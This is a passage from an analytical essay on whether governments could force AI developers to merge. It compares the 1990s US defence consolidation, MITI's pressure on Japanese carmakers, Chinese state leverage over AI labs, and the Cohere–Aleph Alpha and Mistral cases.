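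The change will probably be gradual, because people still decide which experiments deserve scarce chips and whether an AI system's result is right, and mistakes in those decisions are expensive. A few people who choose the direction of the research might become more valuable if each supervises far more work. A developer would then have fewer employees whose departure mattered, and officials would have fewer people to win over.

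### Which protection would hold

Capital is currently Anthropic's strongest protection. If officials threatened its contracts or frightened some of its customers, it could wait for the courts to rule without raising more money. OpenAI is less secure because it still has to raise a large part of what it plans to spend. DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can draw on the profits of much larger businesses, although officials can threaten those businesses too. Money would not protect any of these developers for long if they lost their chips or permission to sell their models.

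Political influence is the least reliable of the three sources of resistance. It may get a company an early warning, a meeting or a narrower rule, and it can block a bill in Congress that most of the industry dislikes. It is weakest when the president has already taken a position and a rival stands to gain. If the government supported a merger that one developer wanted, that developer would use its influence to help the merger go through.

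Staff are the best protection against a merger meant to improve research, because officials could win the companies' consent and still lose much of what they wanted if employees quit. That risk will deter officials only if they understand it before they act and if employees would object to the merger. Employees might leave a company directed by the Pentagon but stay at one that promised to develop AI more slowly.

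A developer could lose the protection of private capital and staff mobility at the same time, because a falling share price would reduce the value of employees' stock and a wave of departures would worry investors. The danger would be greatest if markets fell while AI systems were taking over more research. A government might then need only a modest offer to get a merger that it could not get by threats today.

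## Earlier state-backed mergers and AI developers in other countries

In the early 1990s, the Pentagon, the main customer of American weapons makers, told them to expect fewer orders and offered to help with the cost of merging. Many of them merged within a few years. Japan's trade ministry tried to get the country's carmakers to merge in the 1960s and largely failed. China's government has more control over its AI developers than either of those governments had over its companies, but it isn't known to have merged any of the leading ones. In these cases, officials got a merger only when the main owners wanted one or had run out of better options.

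### The Pentagon's dinner for weapons makers

In autumn 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of 20 to 25 defence companies to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, told a reporter the next day that it had been a last supper. He recalled in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that Perry showed a chart of how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in business in each of 16 categories of equipment. In seven categories it could afford only one.

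Perry did not tell any company to merge with another. The officials said reorganising the industry was the executives' job, not the government's. Perry later said he expected defence companies to go out of business and that the Pentagon would "stand by and watch it happen", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998).

The companies could not easily find other customers. Lockheed Martin, which Augustine's company helped to form in 1995, made about 70% of its 1996 sales to the US government, and Northrop Grumman made over 80%, according to the Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint*.

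This dependence had grown during the previous decade. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) traces it to the early 1980s, when airlines ordered fewer planes and President Reagan raised defence spending. The military's share of American aircraft production rose from 43% in 1977 to 66% in 1985. Shipyards became even more dependent after the government ended a subsidy that had helped them compete with foreign yards. By 1985, 93% of their work was for the military, and the defence budget then began to fall.

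### Why having one buyer mattered

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The maker of a stealth bomber, for example, can sell it only to its own government, unless that government allows a foreign country to buy it. When the Pentagon cut its orders, all its suppliers lost business at once and few could find other buyers.

The threat was also credible, because cutting weapons orders saved the Pentagon money and Congress was demanding the savings. The probability that officials would carry it out, *p* in the earlier model, was therefore close to 1. Officials who cut off an AI developer's chips, by contrast, would hurt their own country.

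Merging also cost the owners little, and sometimes made them better off. In an invented example, two aircraft makers each spend $1 billion to keep a factory ready for the only contract left, which is worth $10 billion. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $5 billion less the cost of its factory, or $4 billion. If they merge, they are sure of the contract, close one factory and share $9 billion, or $4.5 billion each. Owners might therefore merge even if officials offered them nothing.

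### What the Pentagon offered

The Pentagon made its main financial offer a few months before the dinner. On 21 July 1993 it began to let contractors charge some merger costs, such as those of closing plants, to certain government contracts. It did so partly because the industry had asked, according to testimony in *Defense Industry Restructuring* from GAO, the agency that audits government spending for Congress. Mullins notes that the policy became known as "payoffs for layoffs".

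Congress soon required a senior official to certify that each merger would save the Pentagon more than it cost. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998), a later report with the same title, examined seven mergers that had eliminated about 18,000 jobs. The Pentagon expected to pay $856 million of the costs and save $4.1 billion. GAO doubted that the mergers were responsible for all the savings. About $489 million of the savings came from better business practices at one Lockheed Martin location, and company officials admitted they could have made some of those improvements without merging.

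The payments were small compared with the deals. Korb's *Merger Mania* (1996) puts the value of military mergers at $14.2 billion in 1993, up from about $300 million in 1991.

Help with antitrust officials probably mattered more. They made it hard for Martin Marietta to buy General Electric's aerospace business, a deal announced in November 1992, so Augustine went to see Perry and told him that if he wanted the industry to consolidate, he had "better tell your friends in the government to get with the program". Augustine remembers antitrust officials as very supportive of the mergers that followed.

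### Whether the industry would have merged anyway

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which sell directly to the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5 in the 1990s. Many writers blame the 1993 dinner for this fall, but the count probably covers a longer period. In 1998 *Air & Space Forces Magazine* found that five large suppliers had been 51 separate companies in 1984, nine years before the dinner. Some of the magazine's 51 were subcontractors, and its five did not include General Dynamics, one of the department's five.

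Counts for particular weapons are easier to interpret. The department says the number of American tactical missile makers fell from 13 in 1990 to 3 in 1998, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers fell from 8 to 3.

Mullins argues that the defence industry would have consolidated without the dinner. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief buyer under the first President Bush, had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. Mullins cites research by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield that found the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval. Earlier work by Nayantara Hensel found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed defence spending.

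Mergers did become more frequent, however. GAO's *Defense Industry Consolidation* (1994) counted four large mergers between August 1992 and December 1993, and five more in the first seven months of 1994. The Defense Department also cites a 2018 study that found more merger activity when defence budgets were falling than when they were growing.

The evidence suggests that falling budgets and the wider economy gave companies reasons to merge, while the Pentagon sped up some mergers and helped them get past antitrust officials. It doesn't show that officials can make unwilling owners merge, since Perry's guests mostly had their own reasons to merge.

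### The merger the Pentagon stopped

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman in a deal valued at $11.6 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Suit Filed to Stop Merger of Defense Giants*). The Justice Department sued to stop it on 23 March 1998. It was the largest merger federal officials had ever challenged, according to the department's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase* (1998).

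The two companies were the only suppliers of several systems, including the radar that lets military aircraft detect distant planes. Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote to the attorney general that his department's interests "would be best served" if the companies did not merge.

CNN Money's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998) reported that the companies offered to sell up to $1 billion of assets. They said the combined company would still supply less than a quarter of the government's defence electronics. They abandoned the merger on 16 July, before a trial. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Joel I. Klein, Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust* (1998), Klein said that "Justice and defense were united" against the merger.

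The Pentagon had wanted fewer suppliers, but more than one. Jacques Gansler, its chief buyer at the time, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that officials should stop a merger that would reduce two competitors to one. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory that companies merge partly to escape dependence helps explain this, because the Pentagon would have had little power over a sole radar supplier.

The Defense Department now thinks consolidation went too far. It wants closer scrutiny of mergers because three companies supply 90% of its missiles, although it says studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices. The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to push for a single AI developer.

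### Japan's attempt to combine its carmakers

In the early 1960s Japan was preparing to open its market to foreign cars. Officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) feared that General Motors and Ford would crush the country's many small carmakers. In 1961 they proposed sorting the companies into three groups, for mass-market cars, minicars and specialised vehicles.

In 1963 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, drafted a law to give itself stronger powers over chosen industries, including cars. Officials, companies and banks would have planned each industry together, and companies that cooperated would have received cheap loans, tax breaks and exemptions from antitrust law. Banks did not want officials to influence their lending, and many business leaders feared a return to wartime controls. Parliament let the bill die in 1964. Chalmers Johnson argues in *MITI and the Japanese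 Miracle* (1982) that the ministry then pursued similar aims through informal advice, backed by the permits and loans it controlled.

That informal pressure could be effective. In 1965 the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal refused to cut its production as much as MITI wanted. MITI threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo soon gave way. But MITI was asking for a temporary cut in output, a much smaller sacrifice for the owners than giving up the company.

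### Honda's refusal

Honda was already the world's largest motorcycle maker when MITI drew up its plan, but it did not yet sell cars. The planned law might have shut it out of the car industry, so its founder, Soichiro Honda, rushed out a small truck and a sports car in 1963, before parliament could vote. He later recalled telling an official that if the ministry wanted the company to merge, it should buy shares and say so at the shareholders' meeting.

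Profits from motorcycles helped pay for the cars, so Honda could go ahead without the state's money. In the 1950s MITI had decided which companies could buy the foreign currency they needed to import machinery. By 1964 Japan was giving up most of those controls, so MITI had lost one of its best means of pressure. Punishing Honda would also have reduced exports when Japan badly needed dollars.

### Prince's merger with Nissan

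Prince Motor made well-regarded cars, including the Skyline, but sold too few to pay for the large factories that its competitors were building. Its chairman, Shojiro Ishibashi, had also founded Bridgestone, which wanted to sell tyres to every carmaker. In 1965 the trade minister, Yoshio Sakurauchi, helped arrange a merger with Nissan. The companies combined in August 1966, and the state's development bank lent money to support the deal.

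Honda may have been able to refuse because it had its own money, while Prince needed outside funding. But Soichiro Honda also wanted to build cars, whereas Ishibashi was willing to give up his car company, so comparing the two companies can't show whether money or what each man wanted mattered more.

Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, is a third case. It stayed independent even though it was not rich and relied on Sumitomo Bank. Its president, Tsuneji Matsuda, obtained a licence for the rotary engine in 1961, partly because a technology its rivals lacked would strengthen the case for keeping the company separate. After the oil crisis of 1973 nearly ruined Toyo Kogyo, the bank took control of its recovery, and in 1979 Ford bought about a quarter of the shares. The owners did eventually lose much of their control because of weak finances, but they lost it to a bank and an American carmaker,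 long after the ministry's plan had failed.

In the 1960s, the wishes of the main owners therefore seem to have mattered as much as money. Owners with little money could hold out for years as long as a bank kept lending. The ministry could do most for owners who were ready to sell.

MITI's plan would probably also have been a mistake, since Honda became one of Japan's most successful car exporters. Officials who choose which AI developers should survive could make the same error, especially while nobody knows which technical approach will work best.

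### What the Chinese state controls

China's government has most of the powers that MITI wanted and several others. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, state purchasing, partnerships with state-owned companies and control over who gets computing power. Foreign reporters often learn about official pressure on a Chinese company from unnamed sources, so the details are less certain than those in an American company's filings.

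The state could press China's leading developers in different ways. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models, so officials had no outside investors to press when it became famous in January 2025. Alibaba is a large listed company, and regulators have already acted against it. They stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, the next year. A state fund later took 1% of one of its media subsidiaries. Alibaba also disclosed in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Officials who wanted Moonshot to join a larger group could start by pressing Alibaba.

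Local governments have also invested in AI developers. In March 2025 the Beijing developer Zhipu announced investments from funds backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These cities want local jobs and offices, so they might resist a merger that moved the work to Beijing.

China also controls which chips its developers use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, it reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after trying, with official encouragement, to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. American developers can buy the best chips for data centres in the United States without a licence, whereas a Chinese developer needs both the American and Chinese governments to allow the sale.

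Under rules from 2023, a company must register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered more than 300 services by early 2025. A developer that was refused registration could not offer its chatbot to the public in China. However, several Chinese developers publish their model weights, so customers elsewhere can run the models themselves.

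The state also limits where staff can go. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits weaken a protection that American developers have, which is that their staff can leave. A DeepSeek researcher who disliked a merger could still move to a competitor in China, but would find it much harder to get a job in California or London.

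### Why China has not merged its developers

Despite these powers, no official order to merge leading Chinese AI developers has become public. The government has merged companies it already owned, such as the two train makers that became CRRC in 2015, but those mergers did not require a private founder's agreement.

Hygon, a chip designer, and Sugon, a server maker, announced in May 2025 that they would merge, but abandoned the plan in December. Both have links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the merger fitted Beijing's wish for stronger domestic suppliers.

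The Cairo Review attributes the restraint partly to the risk that a developer that spent its time reporting to bureaucrats would fall behind, even with plenty of state computing power. Officials can also direct private companies through registration, chips and contracts, so they gain less from owning or merging them.

It lists conditions that might make Beijing go further: a developer that became indispensable and resisted guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or a loss of control over computing. Even then, it expects officials to begin with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and direct control over who gets computing power. A Taiwan crisis seems the most likely of these to lead to consolidation, because it could cut off the supply of chips and make it urgent to pool the remaining ones.

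China is strong evidence that leverage alone does not produce mergers. Its officials would meet most of the earlier tests for leverage over developers more easily than officials in Washington, because they can withhold things that developers can't replace and courts are unlikely to stop them. But they apparently prefer to have several developers competing.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine in April 2026 and signed a formal agreement in September, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026). The combined company would be worth about $20 billion, employ more than 1,000 people, and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. ITPro reported in September that the companies expected to close the deal in 2026.

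Aleph Alpha had few good alternatives to merging with Cohere. It stopped trying to build ever larger language models in 2024, because its founder, Jonas Andrulis, no longer thought a purely European model could pay for itself. Andrulis lost his job as chief executive in October 2025. Aleph Alpha's most important shareholder was the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and held more than 20% of the company, according to The Decoder. Schwarz is putting $600 million into the merger, and its cloud service will host Cohere's systems.

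Schwarz's role resembles Ishibashi's at Prince, in that each was a wealthy owner with another business and supported a merger that a government also wanted. Neither case shows that the government could have brought about the merger against the owner's wishes.

The German government had some influence because it was a customer. The Decoder cites a person familiar with the plans as saying that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the federal digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere. Germany's promise to buy from the combined company and favour controllable, locally hosted systems made those contracts more valuable. No report describes a government threat to cancel them.

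Canada had already promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing power in December 2024. ServerNews, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion. That would be 15% of the combined company's value, a much larger share than the Pentagon paid towards the deals of the 1990s. As of September, the investment was only a possibility.

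In return, the companies reaffirmed plans to invest in both countries and mentioned governance safeguards to protect digital sovereignty (Cohere, 2026). Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects the two sides to share power even though Cohere is the buyer. He told ITPro that German investors, especially Schwarz, were supplying the capital and political backing (*Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*).

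If regulators approve the merger, it will remove an independent AI company, but not a frontier developer. At its listing, Anthropic was valued at about 75 times as much as the combined company.

### Mistral and the French state

France supports Mistral, a Paris AI developer, partly through Bpifrance, the state investment bank, which owns shares in it. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron urged people on television to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was an early adviser and shareholder.

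Most of Mistral's money comes from private investors. The Dutch company ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories, became its largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. A developer that can raise that much doesn't need a state rescue, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said the company is not for sale. No French official is known to have pressed Mistral to merge.

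French rules on foreign investment cover AI, so the government could block an American company from buying Mistral. If Mistral ran short of money, officials could use this power to steer a sale without forcing one. Excluding American buyers would leave Mistral's owners with fewer offers, and officials could help a European buyer they preferred.

A merger can also fail when both the companies and their governments support it. In 2019 the European Commission blocked Siemens and Alstom from merging their train businesses, although the French and German governments supported the deal. The Commission could also review a merger between Mistral and a large competitor.

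### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare

| Case | Dependence on the state | Other options | What officials offered or threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons makers, 1993–97 | Very high | Few | Fewer orders, some costs, antitrust support | Many mergers |
| Lockheed and Northrop, 1997–98 | Very high | Staying separate | A lawsuit to stop their merger | They abandoned it |
| Honda, 1961–64 | Moderate | Motorcycle profits | A law that might shut it out of cars | Stayed independent |
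| Prince, 1965–66 | Moderate | Few sources of money | Help finding a partner, a state loan | Merged with Nissan |
| Leading Chinese AI developers, 2025–26 | Very high | Few inside China | Control over chips, registration and travel | No known merger |
| Aleph Alpha, 2026 | Considerable | Few | Purchases and public support | Agreed to join Cohere |
| Mistral, 2025–26 | Moderate | Private investors | Purchases and a small shareholding | Stayed independent |

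Anthropic is very unlike the weapons makers. Government contracts provide less than 1% of its revenue, compared with about 70% at Lockheed Martin, and demand for its products has been growing very fast. Its dependence on the government could rise as the weapons makers' did, if private customers left and the government bought more. For example, Alder, the invented developer, might have $60 billion of revenue, including $1 billion from the government. If private customers cut their spending by two-thirds and the government raised its own to $10 billion to keep Alder going, government work would make up about a third of Alder's revenue, which is still less than half of Lockheed Martin's share.

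Google is closer to Honda, since its search and advertising profits pay for DeepMind's research, much as motorcycles paid for Honda's first cars. But those profits also expose Google to pressure, because the US government has won antitrust cases over both businesses. MITI had no comparable power over Honda's motorcycle business.

OpenAI could come to resemble Prince if investors stopped funding its building plans. It would need far more money than it earned, and a richer company could provide it. But the charitable foundation that controls OpenAI could not dispose of the company as easily as Ishibashi disposed of Prince. Google and Amazon have enough money to do at Anthropic what Schwarz did at Aleph Alpha, but neither has the voting power to do it.

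The comparison is weaker on staff. Augustine said that the aerospace industry lost 40% of its employees in the three years after the dinner. Engineers who disliked a merger had few other employers to choose from, whereas several companies would compete to hire an unhappy AI researcher today. Weapons makers had to keep factories open, while a developer can copy its model weights to another data centre. A government that merged two AI developers would therefore save less money by closing sites, and staff departures would be a greater risk.

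The aims also differed. The Pentagon wanted lower costs, MITI wanted companies large enough to resist foreign competition, and Germany and Canada wanted an alternative to American suppliers. Officials who wanted to slow AI development or win a race with China might tolerate higher costs and more departures than these governments did.

These cases are too few to separate the effects of finance, ownership and government pressure. Prince and Aleph Alpha were both short of money and had a major shareholder who favoured a deal, so either factor could explain the results. The sample also omits any merger that officials suggested in private and then dropped. Most of the companies that did merge were losing customers or falling behind, and none of these governments pushed two leaders of a fast-growing industry to merge. The closest case is Lockheed and Northrop, two strong leaders that wanted to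 combine but were stopped partly by their main customer.
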